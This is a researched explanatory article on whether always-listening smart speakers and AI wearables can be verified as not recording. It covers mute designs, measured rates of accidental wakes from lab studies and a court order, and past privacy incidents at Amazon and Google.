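# Off switches for always-listening assistants: can anyone verify that the device is not recording?

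## What does an always-listening device do, and what would "off" mean?

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection that carries out spoken requests, such as playing a song, setting a timer or turning down the heating. Amazon introduced the Echo, one of the best known, in 2014, and by 2019 the company said it had sold more than 100 million devices with its voice assistant, Alexa. Smart speakers are one kind of ambient assistant, a device that senses its surroundings continuously so that it can respond without anyone switching it on first. Other kinds clip to a shirt or stick to the back of a phone. These devices work only if a microphone keeps running while nobody is talking to them, so makers offer mute buttons, lights and settings as assurance that they aren't recording when they shouldn't be, which most people who live with these products accept without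 checking.

The usual short answer is that the device is always listening but not always recording, as McClure (2026) puts it in *The reason your Amazon Alexa devices are always listening*. But people don't agree on where listening ends and recording begins. Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) says that before the wake word "audio is not recorded to any on-device storage". Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) write in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* that smart speakers "continuously record their surroundings", but a page earlier they write that a speaker starts to record only once it detects its wake word. None of these sources disputes the facts. A short stretch of sound sits in memory and then disappears, and only some people call that recording, so it is more useful to ask where the sound goes.

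### One request, from the room to the archive

An Amazon Echo's microphones constantly feed sound into a short buffer in working memory, where new sound overwrites old. A small program on the device searches that buffer for the wake word, the word or phrase (such as "Alexa") that makes the device start sending audio. Schönherr and colleagues gained access to the software of a first-generation Echo and found that the model for one wake word took up less than 2 MB and that running it used about half of the processor's time. A detector like that can recognize a few set words but can't transcribe a conversation, which is one reason the rest of the work happens on Amazon's servers.

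Once the detector's confidence is high enough, the light ring turns blue and the device begins streaming. The stream starts slightly before the wake word because the device also sends the last part of its buffer. Schönherr and colleagues measured this pre-roll at about half a second, long enough to include the end of whatever someone was saying before "Alexa". The device also sends the wake word's estimated position in the stream, and the servers check the same audio with a more powerful detector. If this cloud verification fails, the servers signal the device to stop, but they have already received some audio.

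If the check succeeds, speech recognition turns the audio into several candidate sentences, such as "watt is the whether in men lo park", and selects the most likely one. Another program identifies the request as a weather forecast and the place as ZIP code 94025. It sends both to a "skill", an app for Alexa that an outside developer may have written. The skill returns an answer, the servers convert it to speech, and the Echo plays it. The device opens the audio stream itself, but the servers monitor whether the person has finished talking and determine when the stream closes.

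According to Amazon's current privacy page, *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, customers can have stored recordings and transcripts deleted after 3 or 18 months, or choose to save no recordings at all. Under that last setting, Amazon deletes the audio after processing the request but keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last exchange in that chat. Human reviewers check what the company calls "an extremely small sample" of interactions, for instance to catch that Alexa misheard "Austin" as "Boston". Amazon may keep using systems it trained on customers' data after deleting the data.

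### Six things people call "off"

Somebody who says "it's off" about a speaker on the kitchen counter could mean any of the following.

| What "off" means | What the device can still pick up |
|---|---|
| Unplugged, with no battery | Nothing |
| Microphone without power (hardware mute) | No sound through that microphone; other sensors and the network connection may still work |
| Microphone muted by software | Potentially everything, if the program changes |
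| Listening only for the wake word | The last moments of sound, held in memory; much more after a mistaken wake |
| Processing sound locally without saving it | All speech in range, briefly; text or labels made from it may last longer or leave the device |
| Sending without storing | Everything after the wake word, which reaches the maker's servers |

None of these removes what the maker already holds from last week.

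A hardware mute cuts the microphone's power or signal by circuit, so no program can restore it, while a software mute is an instruction to a program that a faulty update or an intruder could reverse. Amazon describes the Echo's button as a hardware mute that disconnects the power to the microphone. The rest of the product keeps working. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, Alexa may receive the new setting when somebody adjusts a connected thermostat by hand, and nothing in the company's description of the microphone button suggests that pressing it stops this.

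Most speakers spend most of their time "listening only for the wake word", but this state has more exceptions than the phrase implies. The familiar one is a false activation, when the device starts capturing audio although nobody said the wake word. Other exceptions are features, such as the detection of smoke alarms or breaking glass, which owners can turn on for some Echo devices. Drop In lets a person with permission connect to the speaker and hear the room immediately, with a tone and a green light as notice. Follow Up Mode lets people make further requests without repeating the wake word, and Amazon turns it on for compatible devices when a customer joins Alexa+, the newer and more conversational version of the assistant. Some models also appear to use the microphones to help sense whether anyone is in the room, since muting them disables that function.

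Local processing is often the safest of the states in which the microphone works, but its safety depends on what the device does with the results. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined kept a small set of acoustic fingerprints, mostly of Amazon's own commercials, so that advertisements containing the word "Alexa" wouldn't wake it. The device matched audio against these fingerprints locally, then uploaded a log of the matches. The researchers point out that Amazon could combine such logs into a profile of what a household watches. Alexa no longer offers local processing for spoken requests. ExpressVPN's *How Alexa works and why it matters for privacy*, a blog post from a company that sells privacy software, dates the end of that option to March 2025.

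"Sending without storing" hardly seems to count as off, although a menu item about not saving recordings is easy to read that way. The setting controls only what happens to the audio after the device sends it, and doesn't change what the microphone does.

### Off, checkable, believed

Arguments about smart speakers tend to shift between three questions: whether the device is off, whether someone can verify that, and whether people believe it. The answer to one can easily be yes while the answer to another is no.

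Whether a microphone is off, whether people can verify its state, and whether they believe it is off are separate questions. Suppose a speaker's mute button cuts the microphone's power, but the circuit is sealed inside the case. The owner, who can't inspect the circuit and doesn't trust it, unplugs the speaker every evening even though the muted microphone is already off. On a second speaker, the button only instructs a program, which an intruder has altered. A guest sees a red light and believes the microphone is off, but it is still on and the guest can't check. A third microphone is on a bare cable with a visible plug. The plug is in, so anyone can see that the microphone is on, and nobody believes otherwise.

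*Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (Do, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people doubted the mute button and unplugged the speaker instead, even though they then had to wait for it to restart. The paper notes that such doubt can persist even when the mechanism fully blocks the microphone, and attributes this to the button giving no clue to how it works. Users can't tell whether pressing it cuts the microphone's power or only turns on a light.

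That is a reason to build better buttons. However, Do and colleagues define "trust" as users' confidence that the controls work as they expect. An experiment that finds more trust shows what users believe, but it may not show whether the microphone is off, because a convincing fake control could earn just as much trust.

### Why it is harder to show that nothing is happening

One unintended clip in the account's history is enough to show that a speaker records when it shouldn't, but showing that it never does would require checking every hour, every route out of the device and every version of its software. Low network traffic on one night doesn't rule out recording, because the device could store what it recorded and send it the next day, or send a transcript, which takes up far less space than audio.

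Schönherr and colleagues came about as close as outsiders can to verifying when a device sends audio. They used a known method to gain full control of an Echo bought in 2017, made it write out its encryption keys, then recorded and decrypted its traffic. They confirmed that it sent microphone audio to Amazon only while the light was on. This is strong evidence, but only about one unit of one model with firmware from October 2019. Amazon regularly updates the detection software on its speakers automatically, so a later version would need the same work again. For the other brands, they studied the pattern of traffic without decrypting it and reached the same conclusion, with one exception. A speaker from the Chinese company Xiaomi seemed to upload speech that merely resembled its wake word, with no light showing.

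Cutting power to the microphone removes the need to monitor what the device sends, because there is no new sound to send. A person with the right access can check that a particular wire is disconnected, which is easier than proving that the device never records. Most owners don't have that access, but they still have much less to be unsure about, which explains why people who want certainty unplug the device.

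### Who wants what from the microphone

Verification also depends on who wants it and whom they distrust. "Owner" usually means the registrant, the person who accepted the device's terms and whose account it is tied to. Registrants want the assistant to respond only when they call it. They have tools that no one else in the room has. For example, Amazon lets them replay and delete the recordings on their account, including those from false activations.

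A bystander is anyone within range who doesn't control the device, such as a guest, a child or a housemate. Bystanders may not have agreed to any terms, but the speaker still responds to them because makers want visitors to be able to use it. What a visitor says is then saved in the registrant's history. A bystander may therefore need protection from the owner as well as from the company, and a control that satisfies the owner may not provide it. Some people are neither clearly owners nor clearly bystanders, such as residents of retirement communities whose devices belong to a system run by an institution. Amazon's *Alexa Smart Properties for Senior Living End User FAQs* give these residents the usual explanation of the microphone button.

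Do and colleagues write that many people see device makers and app developers as "honest but curious", a term from security research for someone who follows the rules but has every incentive to learn as much as the rules allow. The description fits fairly well. Amazon trains machine-learning models on Alexa interactions and uses them to improve its other products. Skill developers don't receive voice recordings, but they may receive transcripts and, under Alexa+, relevant details from earlier conversations. None of this shows that a maker lies about its switches, and on the one Echo that researchers decrypted, the light did what Amazon said it did. But a company has a conflict of interest when it vouches for the switch, because it also gains from the data.

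An attacker who breaks into the device over the network follows no rules and can use any control that software can reach to try to keep the microphone on and the light off. The maker and the owner both want to prevent this, and a hardware mute protects them both.

### What is on sale, and what may be coming

As of late 2026, smart speakers increasingly run generative AI. Amazon offers Alexa+ on all compatible Alexa devices, so far only in English, and Google has a Home Speaker built around its Gemini model. Amazon has also moved into devices whose main purpose is recording. *Amazon wants you to wear an AI that remembers your conversations*, an October 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar, describes the Bee Frontier, which clips to clothes or a wrist strap, and the Bee Eclipse, which attaches to a phone. They cost $75 or $100 and can record conversations so that the assistant can recall details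 later and recommend things to buy.

OpenAI's first device is known only from press reports. In February, MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed a story from The Information that OpenAI was developing a speaker that learns about its user and their surroundings, as well as a lamp. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, relayed a Bloomberg report in which unnamed people familiar with the project described a screenless speaker with a camera, other sensors and a rechargeable battery. It would draw on personal information such as emails and offer help before anyone asked. O'Boyle (2026), in *Sir Jony Ive's first OpenAI product to be an... Amazon Echo Dot?*, relayed another leak, which said the device would be the size of a hockey puck and cost $300 or more. OpenAI reportedly planned to unveil it in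 2026 and sell it in 2027, though Apple is seeking an injunction against OpenAI's hardware business in a trade-secrets suit. By early December, no unveiling had been reported.

If those reports are right, the table of "off" states will need revising. A speaker that anticipates its owner's needs has to interpret what is happening in the room before anyone makes a request, so it may never be "listening only for the wake word". And because it would have a battery, unplugging it would no longer turn it off.

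## How often do these devices wake by mistake, and what do they send?

A speaker waiting for its wake word holds a moment of sound in memory and then discards it, unless the detector makes a mistake. In 2019 and 2020, university researchers measured how often these mistakes happen and how much sound leaves the house each time. In 2026, a federal judge's order made some of Amazon's figures public. The highest laboratory rates are more than a hundred times Amazon's. Much of that gap probably has ordinary explanations, but nobody outside the company can check all of them.

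### A score and a threshold

A wake-word detector scores how closely the last second or so of sound resembles the wake word, and the device wakes if the score passes a threshold. On the first-generation Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined, scores ran from 0 to 1. Above 0.57, the software logged an "Accept", turned on the light and began sending audio. Between 0.1 and 0.57, it logged a "NearMiss" and didn't turn on the light or send audio. While the Echo was playing music or handling a call, the threshold for an accept dropped to 0.43, so a sound scoring 0.5 would wake it only then. The threshold is presumably lower because other sound from the speaker makes a real "Alexa" harder to pick out.

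Any threshold will miss some real wake words and accept some unrelated phrases, because their ranges of scores overlap. A real wake word spoken from across the room with the tap running may score low, while an unrelated phrase that sounds similar may score high. A lower threshold catches more real wake words but also accepts more unrelated phrases. Makers have some reason to set the threshold low, because people notice at once when a speaker fails to respond but may never notice that it woke while they were watching television.

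Samsung researchers Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026) measured this trade-off at a later stage in *Not All Speech Is Intent*. They tested a program that examines speech after the assistant has transcribed it and blocks the response if the activation seems unintentional. Their test set held 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant, of which 1,309 were unintentional, though this share is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. When the program blocked every activation it was at least 85% confident was unintentional, it stopped 55% of the unintentional activations, but also 6% of real requests in clean audio and 21% of real requests with background noise or other problems. With the threshold at 95%, it blocked no real requests in clean audio but stopped only 3% of the unintentional activations.

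Better information can reduce both kinds of error. When the Samsung team added a memory of past mistakes and set the cutoff at 90%, the program stopped 41% of unintentional activations instead of 25%, and blocked slightly fewer real requests. A more distinctive wake word helps too. Schönherr and colleagues played 50,000 English words to the speakers in ten synthetic voices. After they excluded triggers that their measure of phonetic similarity couldn't explain, 52 words remained for "Alexa", 75 for "Computer" and 2 for "OK Google". They recommend two-word wake phrases, although "Echo", with 23 triggers, did better than "Hey Cortana", with 38. Owners have a little control. Amazon offered a choice of four wake words on the Echo, and in April 2020 Google began letting people adjust how readily its assistant responds.

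Even a very accurate detector makes some mistakes because it makes so many decisions. The detector in *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) scores a 1.5-second window of sound every tenth of a second, or 36,000 times an hour. The researchers chose the threshold that missed the fewest wake words while producing no more than 0.5 false alarms per hour on validation recordings without any wake words. At that limit, the detector would raise about one false alarm for every 72,000 scores, or 12 in a day of nonstop talk. The threshold was chosen for a benchmark, not a product, but it suggests what researchers in 2026 consider an acceptable target.

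### What a rejected mistake still sends

Amazon introduced cloud verification in May 2017, and by 2020 Apple, Google and Microsoft were using it too. It limits the damage from a false activation but can't prevent one, because the device has to send the audio to the servers to be checked. On the Echo, one to two seconds passed between the local detector accepting a sound and the speaker ending the upload and turning off its light. By then the speaker had uploaded the pre-roll and the phrase that resembled the wake word, which together lasted at least one to two seconds. That is three or four words at the pace of television dialogue.

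If the servers' detector makes the same mistake, the device keeps streaming, and the maker can easily receive ten seconds or more of audio. Schönherr and colleagues found that this happened with roughly half of the false activations, depending on the wake word. Microsoft's Cortana was the exception. Its speaker woke by mistake far more often than any other, but the servers accepted only 8 of its 197 false activations. A maker with a strict server check can use a laxer detector in the home, but the device will then send more short clips.

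A person in the room sees the light come on and go off again, and hears nothing. In 2020, owners of Amazon and Google speakers could find these rejected clips in their history, where Amazon labeled them "Audio was not intended for Alexa". Microsoft didn't show them, and Apple didn't give people access to any of their recordings.

The Samsung program would make such mistakes even harder to notice. It runs after the assistant has captured and transcribed the speech, so it can stop the assistant from answering the television but not from capturing it. A household with this feature would hear fewer stray answers and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the device was waking less often.

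### 134 hours of television

In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) put seven smart speakers in an insulated cabinet and played them audio from 12 Netflix shows, including *The West Wing* and *Narcos*. The speakers were a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod, a Harman Kardon Invoke with Microsoft's Cortana, and two second-generation and two third-generation Amazon Echo Dots. The team used television because it has hundreds of voices and its captions show what was being said when a device woke. The audio ran to 134 hours and just over a million words. They played all of it twice in the US and twice in the UK (without the Invoke, which wasn't sold there), for a total of 536 hours.

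The researchers detected activations in three ways. They filmed the speakers' lights, checked the logs that Amazon and Google keep for customers to see what had reached the cloud, and recorded network traffic at a router, where a burst of outgoing data suggested audio. They counted an activation as false if the captions from around that time didn't contain the exact wake word.

Their best-known result, a rate of up to 0.95 false activations per hour, comes from one device during one show, a second-generation Echo Dot listening for "Echo" during *Riverdale*. Across all 134 hours in the US, the Invoke had 54 distinct false activations, that Echo Dot had 53 and the HomePod had 51, or about 0.4 per hour each. A third-generation Echo Dot listening for "Alexa" reached only 0.18 per hour on its worst show. Dubois and colleagues had earlier posted a preliminary range of 1.5 to 19 activations per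 24 hours of playback. *The Independent* reported this as up to 19 accidental recordings per day, which would apply to a household where people talked around the clock.

Most false activations were short, with a median of no more than about 4 seconds. But a tenth of the HomePod's lasted at least 10 seconds, and a tenth of the Google Home Mini's lasted at least 9. In the preliminary results, the longest lasted 20 to 43 seconds, on the Invoke and the second-generation Echo Dots.

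The mistakes were also hard to reproduce. When a passage woke a speaker, the team replayed it ten more times (only twice for the Invoke, because of a service outage). On every device, most of these passages caused a wake-up in fewer than a quarter of the replays. That may be because many of them score close to the threshold, where a little noise in the room or the microphone can change the result. An owner who repeats a suspicious phrase and gets no response therefore has little evidence that the phrase didn't wake the device the first time.

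Some passages that had reliably woken the speakers in November 2019 rarely did so in February 2020, and this happened more often with the Echo Dots than with other speakers. The researchers suspect that the Echo Dots were adapting to what they heard, perhaps by building voice profiles. An ordinary software update during those three months could have had the same effect.

Schönherr and colleagues tested a wider range of speakers and sounds. They put 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, taped light sensors over their indicators, and played 13 English collections of 24 hours each, drawn from television, news, speech-recognition training data and real dinner parties. Over those 312 hours, Cortana woke by mistake 197 times, the Google Home Mini 16 times and the HomePod 8 times. Amazon's wake words were triggered by mistake 99 times for "Alexa", 77 for "Computer", 57 for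 "Amazon" and 43 for "Echo". Some triggers resembled the wake word, such as "a lesson" for Alexa and "a city" for Siri. Others were less obvious, such as a car horn in *The Simpsons* that woke Alexa. Six hours of recorded noise without speech woke none of the speakers.

The two teams agree that false activations are fairly common around constant speech and that Cortana was the worst. They disagree about the HomePod, which was among the worst speakers in one laboratory and the best in the other, where its hourly rate of false activations was less than a tenth as high. Neither paper explains the difference. Apple may have updated the software between the tests, or the choice of shows may matter more than either team assumed.

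The two studies also disagree about repeatability. Schönherr and colleagues found that about three quarters of the false activations on Amazon and Google speakers recurred in at least four of ten replays. Part of the reason may be that they used the replays to confirm each trigger, so they would have dropped any that never recurred. They also excluded activations caused by words related to the wake word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa", while Dubois and colleagues counted any activation not caused by the exact word. Because two careful studies differ this much, I would treat any single rate as a rough indication of scale.

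### Did the light match what the speakers sent?

Neither team found a speaker that recorded constantly. Dubois and colleagues reported "no evidence to support this", and their caution is appropriate because they looked for bursts of traffic and could have missed audio sent gradually. The decrypted traffic from a single Echo remains the stronger evidence.

A camera can't detect recordings that a speaker makes with its light off, so Dubois and colleagues compared the video with the cloud logs and network traffic. On the Amazon and Google speakers, between 96.4% and 99.3% of false activations appeared both on camera and in the cloud log. In four of the five cases that didn't match, the light came on but the log had no entry, and in three of those four the network traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio. In the fifth, the log had an entry but the video showed no light. The team checked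 the video, couldn't explain the mismatches, and judged them too rare to suggest significant secret recording.

That seems fair as a judgment about secret recording. But the three cases with traffic and no log entry still matter because the log is the main thing an owner can check afterwards. Either the company (Amazon or Google) received audio and didn't list it, or the speaker sent audio that the company never stored. The owner would find no entry in the history in either case.

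Camera and traffic matched every time on the Google Home Mini, 97.6% of the time on the third-generation Echo Dots, 94.6% on the second-generation ones and 81% on the Invoke. They hardly matched on the HomePod. Its background traffic peaked at about 146 kilobytes per second, while a real activation could produce as little as 7, so the method couldn't distinguish the two. Apple also offered no log for comparison. Schönherr and colleagues concluded from traffic patterns that the HomePod sent audio only while lit, but the other team's difficulty is a reason to be less confident in that conclusion than in the one about the Echo.

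The Xiaomi speaker, the exception that Schönherr and colleagues found, is the one case where the light seems to have failed by design. The speaker apparently uploaded near misses without turning on the light, so that the servers could overrule the local detector. This is sensible engineering because it catches real requests that the small detector missed, but it means users can't rely on the light to know when the speaker is sending audio. On the Echo, near misses covered nearly half the range of scores, and if Xiaomi set similar thresholds, the unlit uploads could easily outnumber the lit ones.

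### Amazon's own figures

The laboratory studies exposed speakers to far more speech than most homes produce. Figures for ordinary use come from *Garner v. Amazon*, a lawsuit over Alexa's recordings, and specifically from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to a footnote in the order, an Alexa device makes about 2.4 million decisions a month about whether to wake, and wrongly wakes in about one of every million. Multiplying the two gives

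2,400,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2.4 false wakes per device per month.

This fits the plaintiffs' evidence, which put the average at one to three. The order also gives a rate of about 1 false wake per 100 recordings. If both figures are right, a device with 2.4 false wakes a month makes about 240 recordings in that time, or eight a day, which is plausible for a speaker that sets timers and plays music.

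Amazon could accurately describe the same device as wrong once in a million decisions, once in a hundred recordings or a couple of times a month. Counting errors per decision rather than per recording makes them sound negligible. Amazon called false wakes "exceedingly rare" internally, but declined to call them "very rare" in public because most people would eventually experience one.

The table puts the laboratory results for Amazon devices on the same scale.

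| Source | Situation | False activations per 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | Second-generation Echo Dot, "Echo", *Riverdale* only | 23 |
| Dubois and colleagues | The same device, all 12 shows | 9.5 |
| Schönherr and colleagues | Third-generation Echo Dot, "Alexa", all English audio | 7.6 |
| Schönherr and colleagues | The same device, dinner parties only | 1 |
| US District Court for the Western District of Washington | Average Alexa device in ordinary use | 0.08 |

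The biggest difference is the amount of speech. A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so 2.4 million decisions is close to one per second around the clock, including hours when nobody is talking nearby. The laboratory speakers heard dialogue the entire time. Television and audiobooks may also trigger false activations unusually often. In 2019, Consumer Reports described an early test by members of the same Northeastern University team, in which four Echos had 63 false activations during 21 hours of audiobooks, or 0.75 per hour for each speaker.

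At the rate that Schönherr and colleagues found for "Alexa" across all their audio, it would take only about 15 minutes of speech a day to produce the 2.4 false wakes. Many homes have the television on for much longer than that, so speech alone doesn't explain the difference. At their dinner-party rate, it would take nearly two hours a day, which sounds like a normal household. I find the dinner parties more relevant than *Riverdale*, but that rate rests on a single false activation in 24 hours of recordings, which isn't enough to settle the question. The wake word "Amazon" had ten on the same recordings.

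The age of the laboratory studies could explain some of the remaining difference. They used speakers and software from 2020 or earlier, and Amazon has probably improved its detectors since, though the order gives no date for the one-in-a-million figure. Different counting methods could also contribute. The researchers counted every time a light came on without the wake word. A company has to identify false wakes in some other way, and if it relies on cloud verification, it will miss those that the servers also mistake for the wake word. The order doesn't describe Amazon's method.

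Another figure in the order is hard to reconcile with the average. The plaintiffs cited evidence of hundreds of millions of false wakes since Alexa's introduction. Amazon had sold at least 100 million devices by 2019. If most were in use, one false wake per device per month would add up to hundreds of millions within a few months. The plaintiffs' figure may cover only some devices or some years, or it may be a minimum.

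If the average of 2.4 false wakes a month is roughly right, they would send only 24 seconds of sound, even at ten seconds each. But the judge observed that Amazon's explanation of false wakes implies they would happen at least daily in a household where somebody is named Alexa or drives a Lexus. Even 24 seconds is long enough to include private speech, such as a diagnosis or part of an argument.

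### Newer detectors, and assistants that keep listening

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the speakers on sale in 2025 or 2026. Saraswat and colleagues still describe false wake-ups as a "persistent challenge", and they cite Schönherr and colleagues' 2020 work for a systematic measurement across smart speakers. The laboratory rates therefore apply only to the speakers and software tested at the time, and a speaker bought this year could be much better.

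The companies could fill this gap. In a lawsuit about Google Assistant, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Google to sample 260,000 requests that had begun with its wake-word detector, 10,000 from one random day in each of 26 quarters. If people checked the audio, a sample like that would show what share of recordings were mistakes and whether that share had fallen. It wouldn't show how often the detector had missed a real request.

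Recent engineering papers don't answer the question either. *SELMA* (2025) describes a single model that detects wake words, transcribes speech and detects whether somebody is addressing the device, and that performs better than separate systems. *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection* (2025) reports results on a company's private recordings as equal error rates, meaning the error rate at the threshold where misses and false accepts are equally common. Such results can show that one detector beats another, but converting them to false wakes per month requires knowing which threshold the maker chose and how much people talk near the device.

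Wearables may detect less accurately than speakers because they have less power available for detection. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) describes a detector designed for a tiny chip worn on the ear. It was right on 73.9% of its validation examples, with its threshold set to keep false activations low. The detector is a prototype, and commercial devices may do better. Wearables also go wherever their wearers go, so their false activations capture more bystanders.

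Assistants are coming to rely less on the wake word. Amazon tells Alexa+ customers that they can keep talking for as long as the blue light bar shows. Notebookcheck, a technology review site, found that Follow Up Mode kept Alexa listening for a few seconds after each answer. TechRadar's *What is Amazon Follow Up Mode* describes an older version that kept listening for five seconds, except during music or calls. According to Amazon's *How Follow Up Mode Works on Alexa+*, people can also interrupt some Echo Show devices without the wake word if they are facing the screen and in view of the camera. Owners can turn Follow Up Mode off.

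During that window, the software has to work out whether somebody is talking to the device or to another person, which is harder than spotting one word. Sowański and Leszczyński (2026), in *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations*, built a system that uses the context of the conversation to decide. They tested it on artificial conversations, so its error rate in real homes is unknown.

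An assistant that does this all day needs a very low error rate. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) estimates that a speaker in a home picks up about 100 stretches of speech per hour during the day, and that only about 8 of them are meant for it. If the software wrongly accepted just 1% of the other 92, it would make 0.92 mistakes per hour, nearly the worst rate that Dubois and colleagues measured. To match Amazon's figure of 2.4 per month with ten hours of such speech a day, it could wrongly accept only about 1 in 11,500 stretches not meant for it. A follow-up window that lasts a few seconds contains much less speech, which is a good reason to keep it short.

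It also becomes harder to say what counts as a mistake. Suppose someone asks Alexa for the weather, then turns to a friend and mentions a medical appointment while the listening window is still open. Neither 2020 study would have counted that as a separate false activation, because somebody had said the wake word and the light had never gone off. A light that stays on between requests also doesn't show whether the device is sending audio at that moment. Amazon's *Conversation Mode helps interactions with Alexa feel more natural* describes an earlier Echo Show feature that used separate signals, with a solid blue border when the mode was on and a light blue bar at the bottom of the screen when the device was sending a request to the cloud.

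## How have makers' assurances about listening failed in the past?

Makers admit that their devices sometimes wake by mistake. Other problems surprised customers, such as a microphone that Google had left out of an alarm system's specifications, or contractors playing back people's Siri recordings. The best-documented cases date from 2017 to 2025. Some failures occurred in the device and others on the maker's servers, long after the audio was recorded, so a mute button would have prevented only a few.

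### Google Home Mini, 2017

Google launched the Home Mini, a $50 speaker, at an event on October 4, 2017. People could start a request by saying "OK Google" or "Hey Google", or by pressing and holding the top. Artem Russakovskii, who wrote for the news site Android Police, brought one home from the event and put it in his bathroom. He reported on the site that it woke thousands of times a day and sent what it recorded to Google. Its four lights flashed each time, but he wasn't looking at them.

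Russakovskii found out two days later, and only because the speaker started talking. When he turned on a nearby television, the Mini woke several times a minute and kept answering that it didn't understand. He could also wake it by knocking on the wall. He opened My Activity, the page where Google lets customers replay their recordings, and found thousands of entries. The entries correctly showed what Google had received, but each listed the wake word as its trigger when nobody had said it.

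He wrote to Google on a Friday afternoon and got a reply ten minutes later. The company collected the speaker that evening, and an engineer examined it the same night. The touch panel was registering "phantom" presses that nobody had made, and the speaker responded to them as if they were real. On October 7, Google began sending out an update that made every Home Mini ignore long presses. Four days later it decided to permanently remove all the touch controls on top. In December it brought some of them back as a long press on the side, but people still couldn't start the assistant by touch (MacRumors, 2017).

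Google said the fault affected only speakers it had given away at events, not those people had ordered. It disabled the feature on every Home Mini anyway because, as Android Police (2017) later reported, it couldn't tell which units would record by mistake. Other reviewers had praised the Home Mini that week, and their units worked properly, so a careful test of one speaker would have revealed little about Russakovskii's.

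Google also deleted everything that long presses had recorded between October 4 and 7. This was right for the people in the recordings, but it meant that owners who hadn't yet looked at the log could no longer find out whether their own speaker had the fault.

### The Echo that sent a conversation to a contact, 2018

Amazon assured customers that the Echo sent audio only after hearing its wake word, and that Alexa would confirm before doing anything important, such as sending a message. In 2018, a couple in Portland, Oregon, got a call from one of the husband's employees in Seattle, who had received a recording of them talking about hardwood floors and told them to unplug their Alexa devices. The wife told her story to KIRO 7, a Seattle television station. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation* gives Amazon's explanation that the Echo mistook a word for "Alexa" and then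 the conversation for a request to send a message. Alexa asked aloud, "To whom?" and matched something in the background to a name in the contact list. It then asked aloud whether the name was right and took more of the conversation as "right".

The couple apparently noticed none of this. The confirmation step ran twice, but it depended on somebody hearing the question, and the software accepted an answer from people who weren't talking to it. Senators Jeff Flake and Chris Coons wrote to Amazon that they were concerned the device had "performed precisely how it was designed", according to GigaLaw's *Senators Question Amazon About Echo-Recording Incident*. Their concern was reasonable, since each step was an ordinary function working normally on misheard speech.

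In its reply to the senators, Amazon (2018) called such events "exceedingly rare" and said it knew of fewer than ten complaints about Alexa mistaking a conversation for a request to send a message. But people can complain only if they learn that a message went out, and the Portland couple learned of theirs because the recipient phoned. The year before, a man in North Carolina had reported that his Echo sent 20 seconds of conversation to his insurance agent. After the Portland incident, Amazon said it was evaluating ways to make a repeat less likely. In its letter to the senators, it promised better wake-word detection and fewer false responses, but no specific change to how Alexa confirms a message.

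Amazon also assured the senators in that letter that deleting recordings in the app also deleted them from the company's server, and that only "select authorized systems and individuals" had access to recordings. The US government later disputed both assurances.

### The microphone in Google's Nest Secure, 2019

Nest Secure was a home alarm system with a keypad called the Nest Guard. In early February 2019, Google told customers that they could now use the keypad with Google Assistant. That was how they learned it had a microphone, which Google hadn't listed in the published specifications (Fortune, 2019). About two weeks later, Google told Business Insider that it had never meant to keep the microphone secret and that leaving it out of the specifications had been an error. HotHardware's *Google Put A Microphone In Nest Secure And Didn't Bother Telling Anyone* reported that Google had since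 added the microphone to the product page, under "Audio and Lights".

Google also said the microphone had never been on and would work only if a user enabled it. Tom's Hardware objected that only Google could verify this. Google said it had included the microphone for possible later features, such as detecting breaking glass.

There is no sign that any Nest Secure recorded anyone, and Google could plausibly have left the microphone off the specification list by mistake. The omission still did some harm, because a specification list is one of the few things a buyer can check before installing a device. Someone who wanted no microphones in the hallway would have concluded from this one that the alarm was safe to install. Since Google could add voice control to keypads already on people's walls, the microphone needed only different software to start working.

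### Who was listening to the recordings?

Amazon's marketing said Alexa "lives in the cloud and is always getting smarter". On April 10, 2019, Bloomberg reported that thousands of people listened to customers' recordings to help improve it. According to Privacy International's *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?*, these contractors and full-time employees worked in places from Boston to Costa Rica, India and Romania, transcribing and annotating recordings from homes and offices. Amazon had told the senators in 2018 that it trained its systems on voice recordings, but not that people listened to them.

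In *The ‘Less Sexy Side’ of A.I* (Newcomb, 2019), Amazon defended having people review recordings, saying that they heard only "an extremely small number of interactions" from random customers they couldn't identify. It added that the Echo sends audio only after the wake word and lights up when it does. That was a good answer to the question of when the microphone is live, but customers were now asking who hears the recordings. They could opt out by turning off a setting called "Help Develop New Features", but the name gave them little reason to suspect that it involved people listening.

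Google's Dutch office had made a video in which employees told viewers, "No, you are not being eavesdropped". In July, VRT NWS, the news service of Belgium's Flemish public broadcaster, contradicted that assurance in *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*. A worker at a Google subcontractor had shown its journalists the system for reviewing audio. The journalists reported listening to more than a thousand clips, including 153 conversations in which nobody had clearly said "Okay Google". Some were bedroom conversations, arguments and business calls. Google's terms mentioned that it stored recordings but not that people might hear them.

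The 153 clips are about 15% of the sample, far above the 1% of recordings that were false wakes in Amazon's figures, but that share isn't a good estimate of how often Google's assistant woke by mistake. VRT NWS reported that Google sent reviewers commands that were difficult for its software, and conversation that was never a command is likely to be difficult. Some of the clips were also recorded because someone had pressed the wrong button on a phone.

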